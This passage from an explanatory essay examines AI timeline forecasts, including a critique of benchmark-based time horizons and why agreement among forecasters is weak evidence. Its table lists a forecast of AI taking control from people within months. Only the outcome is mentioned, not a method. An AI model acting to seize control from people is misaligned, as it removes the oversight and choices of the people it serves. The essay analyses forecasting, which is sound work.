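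In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) questions the measurements used in such forecasts by comparing predicted time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's. The comparison is also a reason for caution about METR's estimate, since METR too measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks. But a long-standing gap between tests and real work would not by itself show that AI is improving slowly at real work. Naam's evidence for slow improvement is that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is only a few months of data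 from one company.

### Why agreement among forecasters is weak evidence

Several of the forecasts from November 2026 fall between 2027 and 2030, but they are about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
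| Christiano | AI taking control from people | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| ronbodkin | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | February 2029 |

The event Christiano forecasts does not require superintelligence, and AI that can take over AI research may be far from superintelligent. Tadepalli counts AI that matches top experts at virtually everything as superintelligence, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition requires AI well beyond that level. A forecaster could expect all six forecasts to come true and still believe that superintelligence, by the stricter definition, is decades away.

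The forecasters also share evidence and models. Most of the November revisions followed the same METR report, so an error in METR's estimate would affect many of them in the same direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a formula like Davidson's for diminishing returns, and the November update used a simple model of his as one of its methods. In August Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of a doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher.

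The August update shows that agreement between forecasting methods can be weak evidence. The authors estimated the date of automated coding in three ways, using time horizons, the speed-up in coding and AI companies' revenue. The dates were similar, which the authors found a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. But they used the three methods to estimate only one input to a shared model, the effective compute needed to automate coding. An error elsewhere in the model would affect all three dates. Within three months, METR's estimate had surprised the authors.

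Past accuracy offers only limited help in choosing between forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were also too cautious. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took between six and 18 months. This is a reason to take seriously forecasts that the next stage of AI will come quickly. But all of these predictions were about AI at or below roughly the human level. The step from general AI to superintelligence has not happened yet, so forecasts of how long it will take cannot be checked.

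Some of the forecast numbers will be impossible to check even after superintelligence arrives. If it arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo and Lifland will have been right about the calendar time. But we still won't know whether the last step would have taken 95 years of human work or five, because nobody will have repeated the research without AI.
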